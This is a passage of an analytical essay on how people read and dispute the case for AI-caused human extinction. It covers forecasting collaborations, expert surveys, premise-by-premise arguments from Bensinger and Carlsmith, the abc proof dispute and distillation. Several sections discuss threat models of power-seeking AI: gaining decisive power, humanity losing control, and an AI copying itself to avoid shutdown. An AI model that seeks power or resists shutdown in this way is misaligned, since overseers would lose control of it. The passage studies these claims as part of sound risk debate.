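*Against Doom and Pause AI*, SE Gyges's list of critics' writings, discusses *On Those Undefeatable Arguments for AI Doom*, an essay by the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn. In Gyges's summary, the essay argues that people believe in inevitable doom more because it is a compelling meme than because of any particular argument. Gyges also credits 1a3orn with showing that having a lot of arguments is no merit in itself.

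On this view, a community's arguments gain little support from having survived years of debate. Defenders drop the versions that critics can beat and keep repeating the others, and they would do this for a false conclusion too. Survival is good evidence only if a false argument would have failed by now, and a false prediction about machines that do not yet exist could last a long time.

Gyges adds that the believers have not changed their opinions as the facts changed. In older scenarios, a program in somebody's basement rapidly improved itself, but training a leading model now takes far more computers than a basement could hold. Gyges also thinks language models have turned out to absorb human values fairly easily.

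The people who answered Gyges on LessWrong mostly did not address the claim about memes. One said that few believers think doom is inevitable, and compared the dispute to one about building a large bridge. Getting the bridge right at the first attempt may be possible, but teams racing each other on a tight budget will probably make a fatal mistake. Another pointed to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems at a large company gradually drift away from what their makers want. This shows that some believers have changed their account of how doom would happen, though not their conclusion. Gyges would probably accuse them of changing the claim to escape criticism. A third commenter agreed with Gyges, saying that critics have to construct the argument for doom themselves because no believer has written down all the assumptions.

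The theory about memes also has a weakness, since it explains disbelief just as easily. "It's only a computer program" is catchy too, and people repeat it without having worked through an argument. Gyges's list avoids this problem fairly well. Gyges tried to choose writings that overlap little, and says that refuting any one of them would considerably strengthen the case for doom, which is a clearer commitment than most defenders or critics make.

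### Doubters who stayed for eight weeks

To find out whether engagement changes minds, researchers have to study doubters who stay engaged. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2024) describes an attempt to do this in April and May 2023. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. The organisers recruited 22 people, half of whom thought an AI catastrophe quite likely and half very unlikely. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community suggested the concerned participants.

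The participants spent eight weeks reading background material, making forecasts, and arguing online and in video calls. The table shows each group's median estimates. "Existential catastrophe" here means roughly human extinction or the collapse of civilisation.

| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 superforecasters, 2 domain experts | 11 domain experts |
| Median hours spent | 80 | 31 |
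| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force in the world | 2450 | 2045 |

The sceptics' eighty hours were more than the 67 or so needed to read a million words, although they spent only part of that time reading. Their estimate hardly changed. Its odds rose by a factor of 1.2, while the odds for the concerned group's estimate fell by a factor of 1.3. Many participants said that arguments made during the project had not caused their changes. Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the remaining gap, since each group could summarise the other's case well.

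This result counts against the view that critics would come round if they engaged properly. One objection is that the organisers chose these sceptics for their scepticism. A superforecaster who had taken part in the institute's larger 2022 tournament answered that forecasters there had not moved much either, though they had not been picked for their doubts. One of the two domain experts among the sceptics thought the lack of movement was still informative, because long discussion could have exposed holes in the sceptics' early thinking and raised their risk estimates by a few points. However, the superforecasters earned their reputations on questions that resolve within months, mostly about geopolitics, and according to one concerned participant, several people in the concerned group had records as good or better. The result is therefore fairly good evidence that engagement alone does not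 produce agreement, but weak evidence about the true risk.

The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, so rapid extinction is unlikely. The concerned group started from the extinctions of large mammals on most continents when humans arrived. It also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics thought were of little use for forecasting. In Trammell's model, readers stop reading because they doubt particular steps, but these sceptics had a general reason to doubt any long chain of reasoning.

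A demonstration would have moved them more than a text. One of the best cruxes (questions whose answers would change people's minds) was whether a group like METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. But even a top crux was expected to close only about 5 per cent of the gap. Both groups also said they would learn a lot if their peers changed their minds.

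Participants in such projects fairly often change their beliefs very little. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of participants reported changing their beliefs, 24 per cent reported no change, and about 41 per cent said it was complicated. Some of them said they had learned when their own theory holds and when their opponent's does. Participants in the AI project similarly learned that they disagreed much less about the next thousand years than about this century.

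### What the least worried experts had not read

The best evidence for the opposite view, that people are sceptical because they haven't read enough, comes from a survey. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning and received 111 responses, about 10 per cent. Two-thirds of respondents were academics, and about a tenth worked on AI safety.

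Only 21 per cent said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, while 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard of it. The paper's abstract gives 21 per cent as the share who had heard of it, but the detailed results show that this figure excludes people who had only heard of it or knew a little about it. Only 8 per cent knew much about coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should pursue what humanity would want if we were wiser and better informed.

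The least concerned experts were the least familiar with alignment ideas. Of those who knew scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 per cent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 per cent of the others. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.30 with agreement with that statement and at −0.23 with agreement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks. Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

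The correlations are real but small. A correlation of −0.30 accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation in answers. Part of that correlation may come from the safety researchers, most of whom Field recruited through the fellowship that supported the survey. They learn the terms at work, and they disagreed strongly with the statement about turning AIs off. If they scored about two points higher than everyone else on the five-level familiarity scale, the difference between the two groups would alone produce a correlation of roughly −0.15, even if familiarity made no difference among the other experts.

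Experts unfamiliar with the safety concepts could still take the danger seriously. Of all the experts, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and familiarity with the concepts made almost no difference to this answer.

Field also ran a small experiment, which is more useful for working out cause and effect. Respondents rated nine statements before and after reading one of four passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *WIRED* article on AI misuse that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly, but the effect was not statistically significant. Readers found Russell's passage the most convincing. This fits Gates and Burns's earlier ratings study, in which machine-learning researchers preferred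 material by people in their own field.

The experiment was too small to show that reading has no effect. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 for each passage. Groups of that size are large enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.85 standard deviations or more, which would be a very large effect for a five-minute text. The other 24 respondents, more than a fifth of the total, had dropped out by then, even though the survey was short.

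### Cause, effect and a better study

Field's correlation has three possible explanations, and all of them may be partly right. Reading may make people concerned, as the canon's defenders believe. Concern may also make people read, as Trammell's model implies, because those who find the opening plausible go on to learn what instrumental convergence is. Or something else may cause both, such as a taste for abstract argument, which might lead people to read more philosophy and to trust long chains of reasoning more. Friends matter too. Sempere has noticed that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of the community lives, often become more worried about AI, which he blames on social pressure. The MIRI employee agreed that there was some social pressure but thought outsiders faced more in the opposite direction.

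Neither study tested what the canon's defenders usually recommend, which is long reading by someone who is still undecided. Participants in the adversarial collaboration had weeks, but they already held firm views. Field's experiment included a broader group of experts, but they had only five minutes.

A study could recruit 1,200 machine-learning researchers without firm views and randomly assign them, in three equal groups, to spend ten hours reading parts of the canon, its best critics, or something unrelated. With 400 people in each group, the study would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. Paying participants 100 dollars an hour would cost 1.2 million dollars, and at Field's response rate the organisers would have to invite about 12,000 people. They would need to ask everyone for a final estimate, including those who gave up after an hour,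 because comparing only the finishers would recreate the problem that Trammell describes.

If the canon group ended up more worried than the group given unrelated reading, reading the canon would be the cause. To test whether concern also leads people to read, the organisers could leave all the texts available afterwards and see whether the people who were most worried at the start read more of them. They could also ask everybody at the start how far they trust long arguments and how many of their friends work on AI safety. If Field's correlation disappeared among people with similar answers, the third explanation would be much more plausible.

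Readers who stop at different steps need different answers, and a chatbot could supply them. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an AI responded to each person's own reasons for believing a conspiracy theory, and this weakened the belief even when people thought they were talking to a human. A reading study could let half of the canon group put their objections to a chatbot when they wanted to stop. If most of them then read on and were still convinced months later, many ordinary dropouts probably stopped because of a misunderstanding. If they stopped a step or two later instead, the objections are probably harder to answer than defenders think.

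Even a large effect of reading wouldn't show that the canon is right, because a good writer can persuade people of something false. The study would need another 400 people to spend ten hours reading an equally polished case for a conclusion that specialists know to be wrong. The pseudohistory that once convinced Scott Alexander would work, as long as the organisers told the readers the truth afterwards. If as many people were persuaded by the false case, and by as much, then people being persuaded by the canon would be no evidence that it is right.

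## What authors owe their critics, and how a field can appoint readers

Lawyers and philosophers use the term "burden of proof" when they discuss whose job it is to make a case clear enough to judge. A reading study could show how lengthy texts affect readers, but it couldn't answer that question.

### Who has to speak next

*Burden of Proof, Presumption and Argumentation* (2014), by the Canadian philosopher of argument Douglas Walton, borrows heavily from the courts. Lawyers use "burden of proof" for several things. The burden of persuasion decides who loses if the evidence leaves the court undecided, and in a criminal trial it stays with the prosecution throughout. The burden of production is a duty to offer enough evidence on a point for the court to consider it. A defendant who pleads self-defence, for example, usually has to offer some evidence of an attack. The tactical burden, which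 no rule imposes, falls on whoever would lose if the argument stopped now, so it passes back and forth as each side speaks.

According to Walton, people who assert something in ordinary argument must support it when challenged or take it back, while people who only ask for reasons don't have to defend anything. Critics could then keep asking questions forever, so some questions need support too. For example, if a speaker appeals to an expert, a listener can ask whether that person is an expert in the relevant field, and the speaker has to answer. But a listener who suggests that the expert is biased should first offer some evidence of bias.

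By these rules, people who assert that AI would probably kill everyone bear the burden of persuasion. Once they have given an argument with some force, critics who want to keep denying the conclusion in public bear the tactical burden. Of the three acts of dismissal, only publicly calling the argument wrong asserts anything, so only that act carries a burden. Defenders have to answer a critic who asks "Why would an AI have goals?", but they don't have to answer "They only say this to attract donations" until the critic has some evidence for it.

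Replying "Read the Sequences" doesn't meet the defenders' burden either. American judges have a similar problem with lawyers who file long documents and leave the court to find the argument. In 1991 an appeals court complained that "judges are not like pigs, hunting for truffles buried in briefs".

Many people who worry about AI would put the burden of proof on the companies that build it, just as an engineer who wants to open a bridge has to show that it will stand. This is a good argument about what companies should be allowed to do, because law and regulation assign the burden of proof partly according to which mistake would be worse. But it doesn't establish how likely ruin is, so a critic can agree that AI companies should have to prove their systems safe and still want to see the argument that those systems would kill everyone.

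### Chalmers asks for premises

In 2023 the philosopher David Chalmers asked for a canonical source for the AGI ruin argument, "preferably laid out as an explicit argument with premises and a conclusion". Yudkowsky answered with lists of considerations. Erhardt (2023), in *Formulating the AI Doom Argument for Analytic Philosophers*, quotes Chalmers as seeing "lots of relevant considerations there but no clear central chain of reasoning", and thinks the two men partly talked past each other.

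Rob Bensinger, who worked on communications at MIRI, wrote out a chain in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023). It is about AI that has the basic mental equipment to reason about all the hard sciences as well as people do. In plain words, the premises are:

1. Without a breakthrough in alignment, such an AI will want to kill all humans if it can, provided that it understands its situation and doesn't value human survival for its own sake.
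2. Without a breakthrough in alignment, it won't value human survival for its own sake.
3. Without a breakthrough in alignment or in global coordination, developers will soon make these systems capable enough to understand their situation and kill everyone.
4. If such breakthroughs are very unlikely to come in time, then, given the claims above, early systems of this kind will very likely kill everyone.
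5. Such breakthroughs are very unlikely to come in time.

"Early" usually means within five years of the moment when a developer correctly sees that it could build such a system within a year.

Bensinger says each of the first three premises holds "as a strong default", and he foresees the objection that three strong defaults may not add up to "very likely". The objection has some force. If each of those three premises and the last one has a 90 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, there is only a 66 per cent chance that all four are true. At 97 per cent each, the chance is 89 per cent. Bensinger answers that he could switch to a probabilistic argument, or stipulate that "strong default" means strong enough to make the fourth premise true. That stipulation would secure the fourth premise but make the first three harder to establish.

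He also warns that people's real reasons for expecting ruin are "a probabilistic update based on many lines of evidence" rather than a crisp deduction, and that different people give weight to different lines. People come to believe most things this way, but they should still write their reasons down. Suppose somebody starts at 2 per cent and finds five lines of evidence, each three times as likely if ruin is coming as if it isn't. The odds move from 49 to 1 against to about 5 to 1 in favour, or 83 per cent. If two of the five only repeat the others, the result is 36 per cent. A critic can check which lines are independent only if they are listed.

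Chalmers also asked for canonical cases for the premises, especially those about dangerous instrumental motives, values and the lack of timely breakthroughs. Bensinger gives dozens of sources, which helps a critic who doubts one particular step. But he admits he knows of no good text that fully captures the view, common at MIRI, that such systems will pursue goals by default. He says MIRI has never written a canonical case for expecting them to be very powerful, and he doubts it has a centralised argument that breakthroughs will come too late. He also hadn't waited for his colleagues to endorse the list. After some fifteen years of writing, the argument's defenders still had no canonical statement in the form Chalmers wanted.

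Erhardt tried a different structure, using utility functions, which assign a number to each outcome according to how much an agent wants it. Most possible utility functions are hostile to human values, because pursuing them takes resources that people need. Developers will use gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, to give AIs their utility functions. Evolution was unreliable at this, since it selected us for spreading our genes but gave us tastes for things like sugar and sex instead. Gradient descent resembles evolution, so it is probably unreliable too. Since most utility functions are hostile, an unreliable process will most likely produce a hostile one.

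A reader can find the weak step in a couple of minutes when the argument is set out like this. An unreliable process doesn't have to choose evenly from everything possible. A poor darts player usually misses the bull's-eye but still hits the board far more often than the ceiling. Defenders can answer that in this case almost all the near misses are deadly too, which at least gives the two sides something definite to argue about. Erhardt, who admits that not every step is deductively valid, asked readers for better formulations, but his post received no comments.

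### The paper that drew 26 replies

Chalmers had made an argument of this kind himself in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), published in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. He argues that there will be superintelligence from three premises: there will be human-level AI before long; if there is human-level AI, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any human; and if there is AI like that, there will soon be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He defines "before long" as within centuries and "soon" as within decades. He adds "absent defeaters" to each premise to allow for things like wars, bans and a loss of interest.

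Chalmers supports each premise separately. One reason he gives for expecting human-level AI is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers who are trying to produce it should manage it too. For the step to superintelligence, he argues that a machine better than people at designing machines could design one better than itself, which could then do the same. He lists ways this might fail, including diminishing returns, where each generation improves on the last by less.

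The journal followed the paper with a symposium of 26 contributions, and Chalmers published a reply in 2012. Because the paper stated its premises explicitly, critics could target a single one. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, for example, found a selection effect in the argument from evolution. Intelligent observers exist only on planets where evolution produced intelligence, so our own existence is little evidence of how hard intelligence was to evolve. Evolution may have needed enormous luck to produce it.

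Chalmers had the easier task, because his three premises support only the conclusion that superintelligence will arrive. He discusses whether it would be dangerous separately, and doesn't conclude that it would probably kill everyone. He was also a famous philosopher, and the journal that published him invited responses, while Erhardt was posting on a forum. Numbered premises make an argument easier to answer, but someone still has to get qualified people to answer it.

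### Carlsmith's six probabilities

The fullest premise-by-premise version of the argument is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2021. Carlsmith asks whether AI systems of a certain kind will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. These systems make plans, understand how gaining power would help them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking and persuasion. He gives each premise a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

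| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive-looking ones that do | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
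| This grows until humanity has permanently lost control | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith therefore arrived at about 5 per cent, which he raised to more than 10 per cent in 2022. A reader who disagrees can replace any of the figures. Doubling the 40 per cent for the difficulty of building safe systems, for example, doubles the result.

Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews from people with a range of views, and Carlsmith published them with the reviewers' own probabilities. The philosopher David Thorstad gave 0.00002 per cent. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, gave more than 77 per cent, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked on the *AI 2027* scenario, gave about 65 per cent. Most of the others gave between 0.4 and 12 per cent. The highest estimate was nearly four million times the lowest, although everyone had read the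 same report. Over six steps, an estimate of 77 per cent requires an average of about 96 per cent per step, and 0.00002 per cent requires about 8 per cent.

Soares objected to the method itself, because he thinks multiplying a long series of probabilities biases the answer downward, a mistake Yudkowsky had named the multiple-stage fallacy. One reason is that people don't fully imagine the earlier steps having happened. By the time readers of Carlsmith's report reach the question about losing control, they should be picturing a world in which companies have already deployed power-seeking systems that have done a trillion dollars of damage. If they picture today's world instead, their figure will probably be too low. People are also reluctant to give any step 99 per cent, which lowers the answer further with each step added. A single chain also leaves out other routes to disaster, such as a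 careless company deploying a dangerous system when safe ones are only a little harder to build.

These are real sources of error, but multiplying the figures still gives the probability that all six steps happen, provided each figure is conditional on the steps before it. Imagining the earlier steps properly can also lower a figure, since a trillion dollars of damage might frighten governments into acting before the systems got any further. Soares himself used the six steps and got a probability above 77 per cent, so people who are confident of each step can get a high answer this way.

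A useful check on an estimate of the chance of catastrophe is to estimate the chance of survival separately. In a 2022 post, Soares argued that survival requires many things to go right, including progress on the technical problem and sensible behaviour by the organisations involved. If survival needs four things and each has a 70 per cent chance, the chance of survival is only 24 per cent. Someone who gets 5 per cent for catastrophe from Carlsmith's list and 76 per cent from a list like this one has contradicted themselves, and has to work out which figures they don't believe.

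Critics can also use the reviews to find what to read. Bensinger's post quotes the part of Soares's review about how AI could gain decisive power. Soares thinks the main obstacle is high-quality thinking, and that the power of thought grows in jumps. He expects he could do things with 100,000 hours of trained software engineers' time that he could not do with a million hours of six-year-olds' time. A critic who assigns a low probability to humanity losing control should answer that argument, and can find it without reading the Sequences.

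### Two readers go to Kyoto

Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed about most of the steps. In mathematics, readers of one very long argument traced its problem to a single step. In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, a respected number theorist at Kyoto University, posted four papers, totaling more than 500 pages, that he said proved the abc conjecture. They present a theory he calls inter-universal Teichmüller theory, or IUT, and rely on his earlier work. His plan for checking the theory by computer lists seventeen earlier papers.

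The conjecture itself is short. It concerns sums a + b = c, where a and b are positive whole numbers that share no prime factor. Let d be the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. In 5 + 27 = 32, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so d is 30 and c is slightly larger than d. The conjecture says that for every ε > 0, only finitely many such sums have c > d^(1+ε).

Few mathematicians could understand much of Mochizuki's papers. Three months after they appeared, the mathematician O'Neil (2012) argued in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* that it was up to Mochizuki to convince others of his proof. If she claims to have proved something, she wrote, "it is my responsibility to convince others I've done so". In her view, others have no duty to try to understand it, though it would be very nice of them to try.

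Two people did try. In March 2018, Peter Scholze, who won a Fields Medal that year, and Jakob Stix, who works in the same branch of number theory as Mochizuki, went to Kyoto and spent most of a week discussing the proof with him. They then wrote a report of about ten pages, arguing that the proof fails at Corollary 3.12 in the third paper, the step that produces the decisive inequality.

The idea behind that inequality is fairly simple. Mochizuki (2026), in *On the Formalization of IUT*, explains that each equation has a "height", a measure of its size, and that the theory shows the height to be unaffected by multiplication by a large number N, apart from a mild error. If h is the height and E the error, then

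N·h ≤ h + E, and so h ≤ E/(N − 1).

The height can't exceed a fixed bound, and a bound of this kind leads to the abc conjecture. But the two sides of the first inequality come from separate copies of the number system, so the argument needs a way to compare lengths in one copy with lengths in the other. Roughly, Scholze and Stix argued that any consistent way of matching the copies introduces a factor about as large as N, which cancels the gain. The inequality then becomes h ≤ h + E, which is true of every height and so gives no bound.

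Mochizuki answered that Scholze and Stix had broken the theory by oversimplifying it, treating objects that he deliberately keeps apart as identical. They had reported that in Kyoto he couldn't give them a convincing argument for the step in its original form. In 2021 a journal edited at Mochizuki's institute published the papers, but this didn't change most number theorists' minds. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University who has followed the dispute since 2012, writes in *ABC is Still a Conjecture* that the mathematical community lost interest after 2018.

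Very few of the mathematicians who moved on had read the 500 pages. They didn't have to, because two well-qualified people had read them on the field's behalf, questioned Mochizuki in person and named the step that failed. Both sides published their accounts, so other specialists could decide who was right by looking at one corollary. This is much better than a vote among readers, because the author also learns what to fix. Until the 2018 report, Mochizuki could reasonably say that his critics hadn't done the reading. After it, the burden was on him to supply an argument for Corollary 3.12.

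### The abc dispute in late 2026

Mochizuki now hopes that Lean, a language for writing proofs that a program can check line by line, will help. Mochizuki (2025) called formalising IUT in Lean an important goal. In his April 2026 progress report he says this would mainly help with communication, because he considers the logic rather simple. He describes a vicious circle in which mathematicians say they can't motivate themselves to study the papers without confidence that the theory is right, which a clear synopsis might give them, while he tells them that they can't really understand the logic without studying the papers in detail. Newcomers to LessWrong who asked for the argument and got a link to the Sequences faced much the same circle.

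His plan has five stages, and in April his group was early in the first, which covers Corollary 3.12. The code was still a skeleton that he didn't consider ready for the public.

A separate group at ZEN University in Japan had announced its own Project LANA on 31 March. According to ZEN Mathematics Center's *For the LANA Project Announcement* (2026), the name combines Lean with anabelian geometry, the field Mochizuki's theory comes from. In July the group published a long report on the disputed step. Woit (2026), in *Various and Sundry*, concludes that the group found a precise gap at the point where Scholze and Stix had said there was a problem. Mochizuki treats two things as the same there, and LANA could find no argument that they are. Woit also says the journal's refereeing failed.

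A commenter on Woit's post quotes passages that complicate this. LANA agrees with Scholze and Stix that their simplified diagram is inconsistent, and that repairing it would introduce a factor too large for a proof of abc. But it thinks Mochizuki's intended argument doesn't rely on that diagram and depends instead on another compatibility claim. LANA calls this claim "not manifestly false" but has no proof of it. Woit, who says he isn't an expert, replies that this changes nothing, since Scholze and Stix never claimed to show that nobody could fill the gap. In ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026), the group suspends judgement on whether there is a proof.

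Kirti Joshi, a mathematician at the University of Arizona, has also tried to rescue the theory. He argued in 2025 that every assertion in the Scholze–Stix report is false, but that Mochizuki's proof is incomplete and Joshi's own papers supply what is missing. He has so far convinced neither side.

Fourteen years after the papers appeared, the author still says he has a proof, but people who have studied the disputed step still can't find one there. LANA's report suggests that Scholze and Stix may have been wrong about why the step fails, but it supports them on the point that mattered to everyone else, that the papers don't contain an argument for it. A field that relies on appointed readers should therefore be more willing to believe them when they say a claim hasn't been proved than when they say it can't be.

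On 7 December 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and a colleague had proved abc and many other famous conjectures with heavy use of the AI model Claude. According to Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026), the two have released only the statements, with Lean's placeholder "sorry" where each proof will go. When the proofs appear, they could settle whether abc is true without anybody having to read Mochizuki, though they wouldn't show that his argument works.

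### Proofs that nobody has to read

Appointed readers have limits even in mathematics. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that the way grocers stack oranges wastes the least space. The proof relied on long computer calculations. A panel of twelve referees worked on it for years and reported that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct but couldn't check everything. Hales then led a project, finished in 2014, to turn it into a formal proof. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Such a proof has so many steps that a computer has to check it.

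Since then AI has made formal proofs far more common. In early November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which is roughly that on most inputs a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer. Its AI system found the proof on the third day of a run, and Lean certified it. Scott Aaronson, who co-proposed the conjecture, has a list of ten signs of a wrong proof that helps readers decide what to skip, but nobody needed it here. Experts did go through the proof and understand it, though they could do so out of interest, already knowing it was correct.

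Some certified proofs are too long for anyone to read. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also written with Claude, runs to 17 million lines of Lean, according to ITmedia NEWS (2026), a Japanese technology site. Reading it at one line every five seconds would take about 23,600 hours, or nearly twelve working years. The Lean community certified the proof after several checks.

Tao's *Palomar* (2026), which announces a registry of proofs verified in Lean, lists what people still have to confirm: that the formal statements have proofs that pass the checker, that the proofs use no tricks such as added axioms, and that the statements mean what the authors say they mean in ordinary language. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends running such tests on all AI-generated code, and notes that Lean has had a bug that could let a false proof through. When OpenAI released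 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45 per cent came with some Lean code. The authors have since withdrawn three papers, none of which had any, because of a sign error.

Sometimes very little is left to read. The Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem ends in a few-line statement that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, compared parts of the proof with the papers it draws on and found that its intermediate results often differ from theirs, though none of the differences he investigated was a mathematical error. A reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can ignore these differences and check the last few lines.

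### Why Lean can't check the case for ruin

Given the five premises of Bensinger's argument, Lean could confirm almost instantly that the conclusion follows, provided that "strong default" means what Bensinger stipulates. But the premises would have to be entered as axioms. In mathematics, adding an axiom that states what you want to prove is the kind of cheating that Tao's checks are meant to catch. In an argument about the world, every important premise has to be an axiom, and Lean can't check whether any of them is true.

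Many of the terms also lack a definition precise enough to write in Lean. Bensinger says that AI able to do science at a human level has no formal definition, and that people with a deep formal understanding of such reasoning could probably do things with AI that nobody can do today. Erhardt's claim that most utility functions are hostile to human values needs a rule for counting infinitely many functions. One rule may make nearly all of them hostile while another makes many of them harmless. Choosing the rule that matches how companies train AI is an empirical problem.

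Lean could check the mathematical parts of the canon, such as the theorems about expected utility, but few informed critics dispute those proofs. They doubt that a trained neural network meets the theorems' conditions, or that meeting them would make it dangerous. Resolving those doubts requires experiments and judgement.

Someone therefore has to read the case for ruin and compare its premises with what is known about real systems. Sharing the reading would take only minutes of each member's time, but choosing the readers is harder than it was for the abc conjecture. Number theorists mostly agree on what a proof is, so they could accept a ten-page report from two specialists. Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed even about how far to trust a six-step argument.

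The field could still ask its readers for the kind of report Scholze and Stix wrote. Each reader would name the premise they doubt most, quote the best defence of it they found, and send the author their objection before publishing. If Carlsmith's reviewers had all done this, an outsider could see whether Thorstad and Soares disagree mainly about how hard it is to build safe systems, about how far a dangerous one would get, or about everything. The author's reply should appear with the report, as Mochizuki's did, so that people who have read neither the canon nor its critics can compare two short accounts of the same step.

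## How long arguments are shortened, and what organised efforts produced

Appointed readers can report on one disputed premise, but anyone who wants the whole argument still has to read the same long texts. Distillation could help them. It means rewriting an argument to make it shorter and easier to follow while keeping the parts its conclusion depends on.

### What a distiller does

A distiller works backwards from the conclusion to find the claims it depends on. New readers lack background that the author took for granted, so the distiller has to add explanation as well as cut repetition. Someone who doesn't know the subject should then read the result. The distiller can test their understanding by giving them an objection that the original answers and seeing whether they can answer it. This is better than asking whether the text was clear, because people often think they have understood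 something when they haven't.

A passage of roughly 350 words in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* argues that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try". An obvious 18-word summary is that developers must align a dangerously capable AI correctly on the first try, because a failure would kill everyone. The table shows what this summary leaves out.

| In the original passage | Kind of material | What a reader of the 18 words may think |
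|---|---|---|
| Five examples of a "dangerous" system, such as one that could get onto the internet and pay someone to assemble tiny machines it had designed | Examples that fix a term's meaning | Chatbots count as dangerous, so events have already refuted the claim |
| An admission that people can learn a lot from weaker systems | Answer to an objection | Yudkowsky forgot that engineers run tests |
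| The point that only sufficiently catastrophic errors prevent learning | Qualification | Every mistake is fatal |
| The remark that people with unlimited retries would find out which ideas work | Qualification | Alignment is impossible |
| The complaint that nobody can tell researchers which parts they must get right | Supporting reason | Developers only need to be careful |
| A second statement that most of the danger comes from having one try | Repetition | No misunderstanding |

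Only the repetition was safe to cut. A version of 63 words does much better:

> Developers can learn from weaker AI systems, whose failures people survive. At some point developers will run one capable enough to kill everyone, for instance by getting onto the internet and paying someone to assemble tiny machines it has designed. If that system's goals are wrong, nobody will be left to correct the mistake. People would probably solve the problem if they had unlimited attempts.

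This restores most of what the 18 words left out, at less than a fifth of the original length. Neither this version nor the original passage explains why lessons from weaker systems might not apply to dangerous ones. Yudkowsky argues for that in later entries, so a distiller would have to include some of that material here.

### Research debt and the journal Distill

Olah and Carter (2017), in *Research Debt*, explain why researchers do so little of this work. Programmers speak of technical debt when they take shortcuts that save time now and cause trouble later. Researchers run up a similar debt when they publish ideas that they haven't fully digested or explained, because everyone who comes later has to do the digesting. If a writer spends a hours on an explanation and each of N readers spends b hours understanding it, the total cost is

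a + bN.

If an extra hour of writing saves each reader one minute, it saves time overall once there are more than 60 readers. Olah's blog posts had over 100,000 readers on average, so saving each reader one second would save nearly 30 hours per post.

By this arithmetic, distilling the canon would be worth a great deal of effort. For 1,000 readers of the million-word Sequences, a version a tenth as long would save about 60,000 hours. In the worked example of the reading rule, a lone reader would do as well with the short version even if it were only half as likely as the full text to convince them of a true claim. But cutting the counter-arguments might also make a false claim more convincing. If f, the chance that a false claim convinces the reader, rose from 0.1 to 0.2, the reader would lose 49 of the 60 hours they had saved.

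Olah and Carter say distillation is hard because a good explanation often changes the idea itself, which can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery. A field therefore can't hand the job to people who don't know the subject. Olah and Carter also say that if we can't explain an idea well, we often don't understand it as well as we could. This may apply to the defenders of the AGI ruin argument, who had no canonical statement to give Chalmers.

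Olah and Carter blamed the shortage of distillers mainly on career incentives, since explaining other people's results didn't count as research. Distill, the online machine-learning journal they helped to start, was meant to fix this by publishing explanations and interactive diagrams as academic papers. In an update, Distill (2018) described its main service as "legitimizing non-traditional research artifacts" and said that this required quality, not quantity. It published very little. ML Anthology's *Distill 2017* lists five papers for that year, three of them written or co-written by Olah or Carter.

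On 2 July 2021, Distill's editors announced a one-year hiatus that might be extended indefinitely. They no longer believed that authors needed a journal. Universities that were open to unusual formats took good articles seriously wherever they appeared, while other universities ignored even those published in Distill. According to Distill (2021), the main obstacle was the effort these articles take and the rare combination of scientific and design skills they require. Volunteer editors had often spent 50 hours or more improving a single early article, and several burned out. They also found it hard to coach authors and then reject them. ML Anthology lists no volume after 2021.

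Distill covered how neural networks work, not whether AI will kill everyone. Its experience is still relevant because it had capable people, a large audience and a subject in which readers could check the claims. A volunteer group trying to condense the ruin argument would probably find the work harder.

### The call for distillers

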